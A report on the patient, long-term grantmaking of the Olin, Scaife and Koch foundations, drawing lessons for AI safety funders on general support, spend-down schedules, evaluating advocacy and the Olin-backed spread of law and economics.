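# Patient ideological philanthropy by the Olin, Scaife and Koch foundations as a model for AI safety funders

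## The three groups of foundations and the AI safety funders compared with them

The John M. Olin Foundation, the Scaife foundations and the Koch foundations are American grantmakers that funded conservative and libertarian scholars, law school programs, networks of lawyers and policy institutes from the 1970s on. They renewed much of that support for many years without requiring a change in law or policy during any one grant, an approach this report calls "patient funding". In the same decades, American law and politics moved to the right on many questions. Admirers and critics of the foundations mostly agree that the money contributed to this shift, but disagree about how much it contributed and whether the shift was good.

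### The Olin Foundation

John M. Olin (1892–1982) expanded his family's gunpowder mill in Alton, Illinois, into a large chemicals and arms business. He set up his foundation in 1953, and for almost two decades it gave conventionally, to Cornell, his old university, and to assorted other causes. Its giving became political in the early 1970s. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How spend-down can work for ideological giving*, a friendly account from an association of mostly conservative donors, traces the change to Vietnam-era disturbances on campuses, including Cornell. Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) adds that Olin thought the government was overregulating his companies. He wanted his fortune "to help preserve the system which made its accumulation possible", which to him meant free enterprise and limited government. He made William Simon, a former Treasury Secretary, the foundation's president.

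The Olin Foundation held about $120 million when John Olin died, and its assets never passed $150 million, but it paid out more than $370 million before it closed, as planned, in 2005. Investment gains made up much of the difference. James Piereson, its last president, told Philanthropy Roundtable that it earned steady returns of 12 to 18 percent during the long rise in share prices between 1982 and 2000. In the late 1980s and early 1990s the foundation spent about $20 million a year, roughly three times what a permanent foundation of its size would usually spend.

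### The Scaife foundations

Richard Mellon Scaife, a Pittsburgh newspaper publisher, inherited his money from the Mellon banking and oil fortune. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Richard Mellon Scaife, 82, billionaire publisher* (2014), his giving "helped redefine the American right wing" in the 1980s and 1990s. His mother, Sarah Mellon Scaife, began the family's philanthropy. She gave mainly to museums, universities and medicine in Pittsburgh, including $35,000 to the laboratory where Jonas Salk developed his polio vaccine. DeSmog's *Scaife Family Foundations*, a hostile profile, dates the major conservative funding to 1973, when her son took control. Scaife said his purpose was to support "limited government, individual rights, and a strong defense".

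The best-known total for Scaife's political giving is the Washington Post's 1999 count of $340 million, which he and the foundations he and his family controlled gave to conservative causes and institutions between 1962 and 1998. In 1999 dollars that is about $620 million. The figure appears in the profile by InfluenceWatch, a site run by the Capital Research Center, a Scaife grantee. Militarist Monitor, a critic of the foundations, gives a total of $635 million for 1985 to 2012, from a database called Conservative Transparency. That total covers all the Scaife foundations and doesn't separate political grants from others. It also overlaps the Post's count by fourteen years, so the two totals can't be added together.

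The Scaife foundations are still active. Scaife died in 2014, and his will left $369.4 million to each of two foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Bequests Put Conservative Billionaire Richard Scaife Atop List of America's 50 Biggest* (2016). One, the Allegheny Foundation, gives mostly to charities in western Pennsylvania. The other, the Sarah Scaife Foundation, is the political one. Its 2024 tax return, *Form 990-PF*, lists assets with a market value of $1.026 billion and about $45.3 million in grants for the year.

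### The Koch foundations

Charles Koch and his brother David, who died in 2019, owned most of Koch Industries, an oil, gas and manufacturing conglomerate. An Urban Institute literature review of conservative campus giving traces their funding of ideas to the 1970s. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group opposed to the Kochs, says that Charles Koch in that decade urged the board of the Institute for Humane Studies, a libertarian organisation that supports students and scholars, to be choosy about giving to universities. David Koch said the aim was "to minimize the role of government and to maximize the role of private economy".

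No single figure covers what the Kochs have spent on changing policy. *Charles Koch's Book Urges 'Bottom-Up' Approach to Philanthropy* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2020) reports that Charles Koch put his lifetime giving at about $1.5 billion, including about $261 million in charitable gifts in 2019. That total includes addiction recovery, anti-poverty work and much else, and his advisers told TIME that the overwhelming bulk of his donations had gone to civic and philanthropic groups, not political ones.

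Counts of Koch giving to universities are narrower and more useful. UnKoch My Campus, a campaign against the Koch family's influence in higher education, put the Koch foundations' payments at $458.5 million for 2005 to 2019. The Center for Media and Democracy found that four Koch-controlled nonprofits gave $458.7 million to 338 recipients from 2018 to 2022. The totals are close by coincidence, since the two periods share only two years.

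The timing of the Koch foundations' grants matters more than their total. According to UnKoch My Campus, the foundations gave universities $10.5 million in 2009 and over $110 million in 2019, the final year of the fifteen-year count, so about a quarter of the total came in that year. Their grants were far smaller in the earlier period, when conservative ideas were making their way into government. *Buying a Movement* (1996), a report by the liberal advocacy group People For the American Way, lists $6.5 million from the Koch family foundations to the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy institute, and $2 million to the Institute for Humane Studies, both for 1986 to 1990. Any effect Koch money had on policy in the Reagan years came from sums of about that size, before the foundations gave hundreds of millions.

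Any count also depends on which entities you include. The Center for Public Integrity gives the example of the Knowledge and Progress Fund, of which Charles Koch was a director. The fund's only gift in 2013 was $4.85 million to Donors Trust, a charity that conservative donors use mainly to pass money to think tanks and media outlets.

The Koch group is the largest of the three today. It centres on Stand Together, a donor network that Charles Koch founded in 2003. In 2022 he transferred $4.3 billion of company stock to a new nonprofit, Believe in People. That was nearly three times what he said in 2020 he had given in his lifetime. In an internal memo, *From Stand Together CEO Brian Hooks*, Hooks (2023) confirmed the sum and told staff that Believe in People had begun making grants to their network. Not all the group's current work is about policy. The Independent's *The new ‘Be The People’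 campaign wants to unite hundreds of millions* describes a ten-year effort to get Americans to solve local problems. Stand Together's chief executive leads the campaign, and about fifty foundations and individuals fund it.

### What the donors saw in the 1970s

These donors believed that officials and judges took their ideas from professors, lawyers and experts, and that universities, law schools and large foundations decided who became one. They saw those institutions as well to the left of the country, with little room for defenders of free markets.

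Their opponents would accept much of this. *Buying a Movement* acknowledges that the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations, among others, were larger and more numerous than the conservative ones. It calls those foundations "centrist" where a conservative would have called them liberal, but both sides agree on the difference in scale. They also agree that campuses changed after the student protests of the 1960s and that environmental regulation, which annoyed Olin, grew. Michael Horowitz applied the conservative complaint to law in a 1980 memorandum for the Sarah Scaife Foundation. He argued that liberals dominated the legal world and that conservatives should respond with public interest law firms (nonprofits that litigate to change law or policy, not for fees) and with networks that could reach law students.

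People disagree about what the new money was for. Olin's admirers say it was meant to defend free enterprise against institutions that had stopped giving it a hearing. The Urban Institute review describes an attempt to limit and then reverse the gains that liberals, women, and students and faculty of color had made in the universities. On either view, a young scholar or lawyer who wanted to argue for less regulation in 1972 had few sympathetic departments, journals or employers to turn to, and a few rich men were willing to fund more of them.

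The donors of the 1970s had a predecessor in Charles Walgreen, the drugstore owner, who gave the University of Chicago over half a million dollars in the 1930s to foster appreciation of "American life and values". The later donors gave on a larger scale, and several of them backed the same projects at once.

### Grants, think tanks and tax law

A project grant pays for a stated output, such as a report or a conference. General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including rent, salaries and a change of plan. The type of grant doesn't determine how long a donor keeps giving. A donor can renew project grants for twenty years, or give general support for one year and stop.

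A spend-down is a foundation's plan to give away all its assets by a set time and then close. Most large foundations intend to last forever and pay out around 5 percent of their assets each year. Based on the figures above, the Olin Foundation was spending at least 13 percent at its peak. The Sarah Scaife Foundation gave a little over 4 percent in grants in 2024.

Many of the grants went to think tanks, which produce policy research and proposals and promote them to officials and the public. The standard conservative example is the Heritage Foundation, which opened in 1973 with money from the brewer Joseph Coors and from Scaife. *Buying a Movement* quotes a foundation director who saw policy as coming off "a conveyer belt from thinkers, academics and activists". On that view, think tanks are the middle stage, turning scholarship into material that congressional aides can use.

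American tax law sorts nonprofits by what they may do in politics. Charities, listed in section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, can take tax-deductible gifts, but they may not back candidates and may lobby only to a limited extent. Private foundations, which are charities typically funded by one donor or family, face stricter rules and owe a penalty tax on money they spend on lobbying. Each must state on its yearly return whether it tried to influence legislation, and the Sarah Scaife Foundation answered no for 2024. *George Soros’ foundations pledge $300M for US democracy amid attacks on nonprofits* (Associated Press, 2026) lists voter registration, civic education, journalism and policy development among the nonpartisan activities that foundations can fund. Foundations may also give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying.

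Groups under section 501(c)(4), by contrast, can lobby freely and spend money on politics, but their donors get no charitable deduction. Believe in People is one of these groups, and Sludge (2023), an investigative news site, called Koch's transfer the largest known donation to such a political group. Olin and Scaife worked mostly under the rules for charities, which make it easier to pay for a professor, a seminar or a policy paper than for a campaign to pass a bill. The tax code may explain some of their preference for ideas over legislation as much as strategy does.

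### AI safety philanthropy

AI safety philanthropy is private giving meant to reduce the chance that advanced AI does catastrophic harm. It pays for technical research, training for researchers and policy staff, and work on laws and standards. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which recommends nearly all the grants of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Forbes India puts the couple's giving at more than $4 billion so far, including over $600 million in fiscal 2025. The largest share has gone to global health, so these totals are a poor measure of their AI giving. That giving began about a decade ago with $1 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and in 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit. Smaller funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose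 main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools gifts from many people.

AI safety funders are in a similar position to Olin, Scaife and Koch. In both cases, a few donors believe that the institutions that should handle a problem are not ready for it, and they hope to change policy by funding people and ideas that would otherwise lack support. Tuna worries that society and its institutions may struggle to keep up with AI. She and Moskovitz also want to give away most of their fortune as fast as they can, much as Olin did, and they have more to give. Their grants in fiscal 2025 alone, across all causes, exceeded everything the Olin Foundation disbursed, without adjusting for inflation. The biggest difference may be how much time the donors have. The conservative donors worked over decades, while some forecasters expect transformative AI,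 meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, within about five years.

### The claim under test

People usually conclude from the conservative foundations that long, loosely controlled funding of people and ideas changes policy more than short grants for set outputs. Consultants hired by Scaife gave him similar advice. According to the president of the Sarah Scaife Foundation, they told him that "smaller gifts given annually over long periods" did more than large, high-profile gifts given once. But they were comparing long-term giving with endowing a university or a hospital, not with three-year project grants, and their advice did not address how tightly a donor should control the money.

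A funder can be patient and still control how grantees spend its money. The Washington Post found that Scaife made most of his grants with no strings attached. William Schambra, who worked at the Bradley Foundation, another conservative funder, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Koch's giving, at least in the past, had been "very directive" and somewhat heavy-handed about how grantees should spend the money. If both men got results, a funder's patience may matter more than how much freedom it gives grantees, and that freedom may not matter at all.

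Some rival explanations rely on neither. Inside Philanthropy's *America's Top Conservative Funder Died Last Week* credits "a relatively small group of very strategic funders" with moving the country to the right on taxes, welfare, education and more. *Buying a Movement* points to the size of the grants, often above $1 million, and to the funders' willingness to support every stage from scholars to activists in service of an openly political agenda. Philanthropy Roundtable praises the Olin Foundation for concentrating its money in a compact period, but that period lasted more than twenty years, so this explanation is compatible with patience.

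The claim is also hard to test because it is comparative. A list of successful grantees cannot show that patient funding worked better than short grants with deliverables. Showing that requires some idea of what would have happened without the funding, and of what the same money would have achieved as short grants. An AI safety funder also needs to know how much time passed between a grant and the first effect on law or policy that anyone can plausibly trace to it.

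## How the foundations gave: long commitments, loose terms and a closing date

### From first meeting to last grant

Allan Bloom was a popular teacher at the University of Chicago, little known outside it, when the Olin Foundation began to support him. James Piereson, who ran the foundation day to day from 1985 until it closed, told the story in *James Piereson & the impact of conservative philanthropy* (2025), a Givers, Doers, & Thinkers interview. The staff knew of Bloom through followers of the philosopher Leo Strauss. He proposed seminars in which students would read great books and then talk with visiting policymakers. The foundation paid for a centre at Chicago to run them, the John M. Olin Center for Inquiry into the Theory and Practice of Democracy.

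John J. Miller, who wrote the foundation's history, *A Gift of Freedom*, says in National Review (2005) that an Olin grant also helped Bloom write a magazine article, which he turned into *The Closing of the American Mind*. The book, an attack on American universities, became an international bestseller. Piereson says nobody at the foundation knew this would happen. Nor did anyone there plan Francis Fukuyama's "end of history" lecture, which he gave at Bloom's centre and then published in *The National Interest*, a journal founded with Olin money.

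The staff found other grantees in a similar way, through people and fields they already knew. The foundation had hired Piereson, who had taught political science at the University of Pennsylvania, because it wanted someone who understood universities. He knew the work of Samuel Huntington, a national security scholar at Harvard, from his academic career. In the late 1980s he visited Huntington, and they agreed to set up an institute. Irving Kristol, who edited *The Public Interest*, advised the foundation on whom to back. Between 1984 and the end of the decade, the foundation raised its spending from three or four million dollars a year to about $15 million. It didn't announce the increase because Piereson thought doing so would bring in more proposals than his staff of about six could handle.

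Some grantees approached the foundation uninvited. In 1982 a group of law students asked for help with what became the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. They wanted a national office, and although Piereson remembers wondering why students needed one, the foundation paid for someone to run it.

Piereson's rule for what came next was to "give them some money and see what they can do." If they did well, the foundation gave more, and if they didn't, it moved the money elsewhere. He kept up with Huntington's institute by going to Harvard often and listening to the speakers. He also says that "we didn't really know what we were doing as we were doing it", although admirers describe the Olin strategy as a finished plan.

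As a rule, the Olin Foundation did not give endowments, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Insider's Guide to Spend Down*, which Piereson wrote while the foundation was closing. A grantee might receive money for decades, but it had to keep asking for it. The New Criterion, an arts and culture magazine, says that it would not have existed without Olin's early support or lasted almost twenty-five years without its continuing help. An endowment could have given the magazine the same income, but the foundation would have had no further say.

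The foundation used that influence against the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Sally Covington describes the episode in *Moving a Public Policy Agenda* (1997), a critical study of conservative grantmaking published by the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy. Some conservatives had come to see AEI as too centrist. In 1986 the Olin and Smith Richardson foundations withdrew their support because they disagreed with some of its policies, and AEI's president resigned in the financial crisis that followed. Covington thinks this may help explain why AEI later took a more aggressive and more conservative line. Olin soon resumed its funding. Dinesh D'Souza wrote *Illiberal Education*, another attack on the universities, as an Olin Fellow at AEI. According to FreedomWorks' *Conservative Crusaders*, the foundation gave the institute more than $6.5 million from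 the mid-1980s on.

So the foundation could wait a long time for results, but it would not tolerate a grantee moving away from its principles. It didn't need detailed grant conditions to enforce this, because every grantee knew the next grant was not guaranteed. AEI could spend general support however it liked, but it could lose that support if its publications departed from those principles.

A grant could also end because it embarrassed the foundation. Olin supported conservative student newspapers, at first through an intermediary, the Institute for Educational Affairs. Piereson says some of the students wrote things they shouldn't have. Critics blamed the foundation, and it eventually withdrew its support. He counts this among its missteps, along with some of its giving to business schools. He thinks business donors in general gave those schools too much money, and that Olin did a little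 of the same.

### How much of it was general support

In *Powerless*, David Callahan (2018) gives the usual account of these funders. He writes that they gave general support, decade after decade, to a core group of think tanks, legal groups, leadership institutes and media outfits, rather than "dole out one-year restricted grants". Liberal and mainstream foundations, by contrast, in his view stuck mainly to project grants for single-issue groups.

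Covington's figures are the best test of this. She sorted by purpose about 2,400 of the grants that twelve conservative foundations awarded from 1992 to 1994. The twelve included Olin, Sarah Scaife and three in the Koch group. The table gives the share of money in each area that she classed as general support.

| Recipients | Total awarded, 1992–1994 | Share given as general support |
|---|---|---|
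| Universities and academic programs | $89.0 million | 19% |
| National think tanks and advocacy groups | $64.0 million | 41% |
| Media groups | $16.4 million | 60% |
| National security and foreign affairs institutes | $15.2 million | 50% |
| Legal organisations | $10.5 million | 62% |
| State think tanks and advocacy groups | $9.3 million | 60% |
| Religious, philanthropic and other groups | $6.1 million | 47% |
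| All recipients | $210.5 million | 36% |

Across all American foundations, the share of general support in 1994 was 18 percent. The conservative foundations' share was therefore about twice as high, but they still gave nearly two thirds of their money for more specific purposes. Callahan's description fits the legal groups and media outlets fairly well, but it is a poor fit for the universities, which received more than any other group. Without the academic grants, the conservative foundations' share of general support rises to 48 percent.

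Later versions of the claim tend to omit these qualifications. For example, the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy says in a summary that the foundations built institutions with general operating support "rather than project-specific grants". Covington wanted mainstream foundations to give more general support, so she had reason to stress it, which if anything makes her own modest percentages more believable. But she relied largely on the foundations' descriptions of their grants, which often gave little detail, and the three years she studied came two decades after the conservative funders began.

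Olin probably gave a little less general support than the group average. Piereson says that about half of its grants went to university programs. If it followed the group's pattern, giving 19 percent of its academic money and 48 percent of the rest without restrictions, about a third of its money would have been unrestricted. This is a rough guess, but it fits what else we know about the foundation's grants. Olin's name is on law and economics programs at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Virginia and Yale, and on a professorship at George Mason University. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Reinventing Philanthropy on the Right* reported in 2001 that Olin had spent $40 million on such programs in fifteen years.

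Olin also paid for books, though how directly is disputed. Covington lists Allan Bloom's *The Closing of the American Mind* and *Illiberal Education* among the books Olin supported directly or indirectly. Piereson insists that the foundation did not fund Bloom's book, only the platform that made it possible. Both can be right, since the grant paid for an article that Bloom then turned into the book himself.

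The foundations seem to have restricted their grants most where they trusted the host institution least. William Simon, Olin's president, had told businessmen in 1979 to stop "the mindless subsidizing" of colleges whose departments were hostile to capitalism. An unrestricted gift to Harvard would have been that kind of subsidy. A gift to Huntington's institute at Harvard went to a man the foundation had chosen, and he could largely decide how to use it. The grant was restricted on paper and for the university, but to Huntington it would have felt much more like general support. Covington's categories can't capture this difference, so they may understate how much freedom the people who used the money had.

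Her data also show that the foundations met their long commitments through repeated, modest grants. The average grant was only about $88,000. The Heritage Foundation, the largest recipient, got its $9 million in 42 grants, and the Manhattan Institute got $2.1 million in 45. Even so, 50 of the 576 grantees received 58 percent of the money. A favoured think tank had several funders that kept renewing their grants, and Covington found that many of the foundations had done this for as long as two decades. If one funder left, the others could cover part of the gap, although AEI's troubles in 1986 suggest that losing two at once was too much.

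### Why Olin closed, and how it stayed patient

John Olin decided to close his foundation because he did not trust the people who would one day run it. Henry Ford II had resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1977, complaining that its programs showed little interest in the private enterprise that had created its wealth. Olin concluded that if this could happen with a Ford still on the board, it would certainly happen to his own foundation. He was also following Julius Rosenwald, an earlier philanthropist who thought a foundation should spend its money within a generation of the donor's death. And he wanted to influence the arguments of his own time, so he saw little point in a permanent foundation if the problems in front of him went unsolved.

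Olin never wrote a specific clause requiring the foundation to close, according to *‘National Review’: Sunset for Olin Fund* (Sommerfeld, 2001). He told his staff and trustees what he wanted and relied on them to do it. Most of the trustees were business associates about a generation younger than he was, and he asked them to spend everything within their working lives. The weakness of this safeguard against disloyal trustees was that it depended on the trustees' loyalty, but it worked because he had picked them himself and they would have no successors.

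The Olin Foundation's money came in two bequests, which helped it last longer. On Piereson's account, the often-quoted figure of about $120 million in assets at Olin's death looks too high. He says Olin left the foundation about $50 million in 1982 and a similar amount to his wife, with whatever remained to pass to the foundation when she died. The first bequest more than doubled by 1986, to about $105 million. By 1993 heavy spending had cut the assets to about $40 million, enough for two years of grants at $20 million a year. The foundation then received another $100 million when Mrs. Olin died.

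Rising share prices did much to extend Olin's program. Piereson's returns of 12 to 18 percent a year make a large difference to a foundation that is spending its capital. A fund of $100 million that pays out $20 million at the end of every year lasts about six years if it earns 5 percent a year, eight at 12 percent and almost fourteen at 18 percent. A donor who spent at Olin's rate in an ordinary market would have a noticeably shorter program.

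The trustees could not plan the closing while Mrs. Olin was alive, because they did not know when the foundation would receive her share. In December 1993 they agreed to spend everything over the next ten to fifteen years. After Simon died in 2000, they brought the closing date forward to 2005. By then the foundation had been backing some of its grantees for more than twenty years.

Olin's closing date was compatible with patience because it limited the foundation's life without setting a deadline for what a professor or a magazine had to achieve. For most of the period it also helped grantees, since the foundation could make larger annual grants. The closing date began to conflict with patience only towards the end. Piereson says that a new program can take five to ten years to mature, and that the foundation became much more reluctant to start new ones once it had a schedule for closing.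 By his estimate, a foundation closing in 2005 has to start its last new programs between 1995 and 2000, or hand them over unfinished.

The foundation planned to withdraw gradually from its existing grantees. It would stop funding organisations that got less than 5 percent of their budget from Olin, on the theory that they could manage without it, and keep funding those that depended on it more. A few of the most effective would receive larger final gifts to sustain them for three to five years, probably on condition that they raised matching money. Law and economics programs, Heritage and the Manhattan Institute were among the favourites in these last years. Miller expected a few payments to continue into 2007 or even 2008. The foundation also moved all its investments into bonds, so that a fall in share prices could not wipe out money it had already promised.

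Piereson also warns that grantees will assume the closing can always be put off, so a foundation has to convince them that it will close on schedule. He adds that staff with money left near the end will be tempted to make "windfall" gifts just to get rid of it.

The foundation also hoped someone would take its place. Twenty years later Piereson named a few donors doing similar work, including the Bradley Foundation and the investor Thomas W. Smith, but said he had expected more. His explanation is that people give money away to be thanked, but conservative causes brought hostile newspaper articles that trustees then had to discuss with their neighbours.

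### Judging work that shows no early win

Piereson thinks the Federalist Society took about twenty years to reach full strength. A program officer looking at it in year five would have seen student chapters, some conferences and a small national office, and might have found it hard to tell whether it would succeed.

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt tried to answer this kind of question in "The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy", published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. Teles is a political scientist who has written a history of the conservative legal movement, and Schmitt is a former policy director at George Soros's Open Society Institute. They begin with how advocacy differs from delivering a service. A food bank can count the people it has fed today, but an advocacy group may have nothing to show for years and then win suddenly, or look close to winning and get nothing.

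Teles and Schmitt compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on carbon emissions, which both ended in 2010. Both had run for many years, with big budgets and broad coalitions. Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think that luck may explain most of the difference. If so, a funder who judged the two campaigns by their results would mostly be measuring luck, and would then copy the winner's tactics for no good reason.

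It is also hard to tell which group deserves credit for a successful bill, because many groups work on it and each has an incentive to say that it made the difference. One group's research or former staff may also lead to another group's victory. Tactics become less effective as opponents learn. Flooding Congress with phone calls, for example, stopped working once everyone did it.

Teles and Schmitt argue that the milestones foundations often ask for are misleading. A win in one state may be a fluke, and a small reform may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem. An early success can also mobilize the opposition. A grantee that has promised milestones will be tempted to keep pursuing them after the political situation has changed and it should be doing something else.

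They recommend that funders judge their grants as a portfolio, over as long a period as they can manage. A funder should support different groups and strategies, accept that most will fail, and ask whether the successes justify the total spending. It should also check whether its victories last. The tax reform of 1986 seemed to be a great success but was undone over the following years, while airline deregulation survived strong opposition.

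Teles and Schmitt's boldest suggestion is to evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organisation can spot and respond to changes in the politics of its issue, whether it attracts good people, and whether others in the field listen to it. Even high staff turnover may be a good sign, if the people who leave go on to bigger jobs in the same cause. No formula will answer these questions, so the funder needs someone close enough to the politics to judge, much as an intelligence analyst draws conclusions from sources she only half trusts. Teles and Schmitt cite the conservative foundations as a model because their staff spent much of their time reading what grantees wrote and did not ask for long reports. They add that boards or donors had given these staff the authority to trust their own judgement.

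When a foundation commits money for a long time, failure may go unnoticed. If a funder expects no results for twenty years, a grantee that is slowly succeeding and one that is achieving nothing can look the same in year ten. The person who judges the grantees is often the person who chose them, and may by now be a friend. Past results don't offer much of a check either. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, written before he became chief executive of Open Philanthropy, found that the largest claimed successes were generally the hardest to verify, and that apparently nobody had studied the returns across a large number of efforts.

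Teles and Schmitt would reply that a portfolio still has to produce some notable successes in the long run, and that an organisation should lose its funding if it can't adapt when its tactics stop working. They also warn funders to discount what advocates say about themselves, and what they say about each other, because rivals are too harsh and friends too kind. Teles later said in *A shield not a sword*, an interview with the consultancy Firetail, that he was "not a complete measurement nihilist". He would ask a grantee what it measures to improve its own work, but he fears that once the donor starts looking at those numbers, the grantee will start producing them for the donor.

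This is a good reason not to judge single grants by their results, but it is less convincing as a check on the funder. Most funders can't wait twenty years to learn whether their portfolio worked, and by then the staff who built it may have retired. Luck also still matters across many grants. If chance decides most political fights, a foundation with one or two spectacular successes may have been either wise or lucky, and the argument that conservative foundations were right to trust their judgement depends heavily on the fact that their side did well.

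Funders can add some discipline while still relying on judgement. One evaluator who replied to the article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review agreed that advocacy is different, but said her field had more tools than randomised trials. Her practice asks clients to set out in advance how they think change will happen, then later checks which assumption was wrong. *Assessing Advocacy*, from the same journal, proposes that funders rate a campaign on nine conditions, such as whether it has effective champions and whether the timing is right, to aid expert judgement. Neither method requires an early win, and both leave a written record of what the funder believed at the start, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that everything went to plan.

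Olin's record gives the critics some support. The foundation stopped funding AEI over a political disagreement and pulled back from the student papers after a public embarrassment, and neither problem took much evaluation to notice. Piereson says little about less visible failures, only that some grants did not work and that these were mostly to individuals. Conservative funders did correct a large and expensive mistake in their support for public interest law firms, but they did so after an outsider, Michael Horowitz, told them what was wrong in a 1980 memorandum.

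## Law and economics: from professors to judges

The Olin Foundation spent more on law and economics than on anything else. The field uses economic reasoning, especially about incentives and efficiency, to analyse and judge legal rules. By 2005 Olin had spent more than $68 million on it, nearly a fifth of the foundation's total giving, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. Some of that money supported economics courses for federal judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2026) uses judges' public votes and opinions to estimate how one such course affected those who took it.

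### An example of the reasoning

Suppose a shop could prevent any accident on its worn staircase with a repair costing $600 a year. Without the repair, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that a customer will fall and suffer harm worth $50,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500 a year. Richard Posner, a Chicago law professor who later became a federal judge, argued in 1972 that a person owes care when taking it costs less than the probability of the harm times its size. Under that rule, the shop may skip the repair. If the chance of a fall were 1 in 50, the expected harm would be $1,000 a year, and the shop would be negligent if it skipped the repair.

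The arithmetic is neutral. A judge who values the injury at $100,000 will make the shop repair the stairs even at the lower risk. But the rule requires the judge to consider the cost of the precaution, and companies fighting regulators or lawsuits wanted judges to do so more often. At the Olin Foundation, Piereson thought economic analysis tended to make people more conservative.

### Manne's courses for law professors

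Henry Manne, a law professor and a follower of the free-market economists at Chicago, did more than anyone to bring this reasoning to other lawyers. In the late 1960s he tried to build a conservative law program at the University of Rochester. The administration and much of the faculty supported him, but according to the Urban Institute he couldn't raise enough money from foundations and the project failed. While at Rochester he did start summer economics seminars for law professors, according to the legal historian Sara Mayeux. Manne later recalled that he had to pay the professors to come. Each got $1,000, expenses and "some very fancy meals", according to Parloff's *Law and economics 2.0* (2008).

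In 1974 Manne founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami, and the Olin Foundation gave it $100,000, its first grant in the field. The center paid for people with graduate degrees in economics to study law, and soon began running courses for judges. It moved to Emory University in 1980. Olin backed Manne there, but the university's administration did not, and this attempt failed too. In 1986 he became dean of the law school at George Mason University in Virginia, where the center is today.

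Manne had sympathetic administrators at Rochester but not enough money, and when he had the money at Emory, the administrators were unsympathetic. Three universities are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a patient donor can't make up for a hostile dean. Olin also kept supporting Manne after the failure at Emory, when a funder paying for a stated result might have stopped.

### Why deans accepted Olin's money

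Manne didn't teach at the most prestigious schools, which frustrated the foundation. Its staff believed that if the leading law schools taught law and economics, the others would feel they had to offer it too.

The foundation got its chance at Harvard in 1985, when the law school's left-wing and conservative professors were quarrelling in public. According to Mayer (2016), *How Right-Wing Billionaires Infiltrated Higher Education*, a hostile but detailed account, George Gillespie, an Olin trustee and an alumnus of the school, offered the foundation's help to Phillip Areeda, a conservative professor he had known as a student. This led to the John M. Olin Center for Law, Economics, and Business. Harvard's president was reportedly delighted to have both the money and a way to soothe angry alumni.

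The foundation eventually spent $18 million on the center. More than half came from a $10 million grant in 2003, which Harvard Law School (2003) called the capstone of an eighteen-year relationship and the largest foundation grant in its history. Stanford started its Olin program in 1987, and Yale, Chicago, Columbia, Cornell, Virginia and others also took the foundation's money. In all, according to Philanthropy Roundtable, about $50 million went to law schools and another $20 million to individual research and special programs. The foundation also endowed professorships, despite its general rule against endowments, and funded a professional association for the field, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*.

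Mayer reports that between 1985 and 1989 Olin paid 83 percent of the cost of all law and economics programs in American law schools. By 1990 nearly 80 schools taught the subject. Without Olin, there would probably have been far fewer programs in those years, but it is less clear that the subject would have stayed on the fringe. Admirers of the foundation like to quote the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, who called law and economics the most important development in legal education since the founding of Harvard Law School. But he had said it by 1986, only about a year after Olin's center at Harvard opened and before Stanford had a program.

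Piereson explained to Teles why the schools accepted the offer. He would have preferred to fund conservative constitutional law, but thought a dean "would reject the idea out of hand". He thought the same dean would be much more open to law and economics, which he described as neutral but with a "philosophical thrust" towards free markets and limited government. In 2005 he told The New York Times he had seen it as "a way into the law schools", and added that he probably shouldn't confess that.

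A dean could defend the program to his faculty because it had real academic content. Its methods came from mainstream economics, and its leading scholars included liberals such as Guido Calabresi, a Yale dean whom President Clinton later appointed as a judge. Piereson's general advice to conservative donors was to find sympathetic professors already on the faculty, help them expand their work, and name the program after a field of study rather than a conclusion.

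Cornell's response to two conservative offers suggests that a program's content mattered more than its name. Cornell had accepted Olin's money for law and economics. Years later Leonard Leo, a Cornell graduate and an architect of the conservative legal movement, wanted to fund a research center there. Accountable.US's *ICYMI*, a press release from a group that campaigns against him, gives the proposed name as the Center for the Study of the Structural Constitution, which sounds like a field of study, as Piereson advised. The Intercept (2024) reported that professors still feared the center would become an outpost for far-right scholarship, and that Leo turned to Texas A&M instead. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because by then Leo was a well-known political figure and American politics had become more polarised. But he was offering something close to the conservative constitutional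 law that Piereson thought deans would refuse.

According to Mayer, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) was the only law school to turn down Olin's money. It objected to payments to students and accused the foundation of "taking advantage of students' financial need to indoctrinate them with a particular ideology". The Alliance for Justice, a liberal group, raised a similar complaint in 1993, when it reported that Olin was paying students thousands of dollars to take law and economics classes at Georgetown and attend workshops at Columbia.

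Defenders of the donors reply that the money only added a missing point of view. In *The "Right-wing Billionaires are Going to Take Over Higher Education" Hobgoblin*, Leef replies to Mayer that conservative billionaires can at most slightly widen the range of views students hear. A writer at the Cato Institute points out that the Ford Foundation shaped American law schools as much as any other institution, by supporting legal clinics and public interest law. That is a fair answer to the complaint that donors should not influence law schools. But UCLA objected more narrowly to paying students to study one school of thought, and neither reply addresses that.

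### What Olin could not control

The academic content that made law and economics acceptable also limited what the Olin Foundation could do with it. Teles found that the foundation had very little control over how elite law schools used its money. Its officers were betting that almost any economics would suit them better than whatever else the schools might have done.

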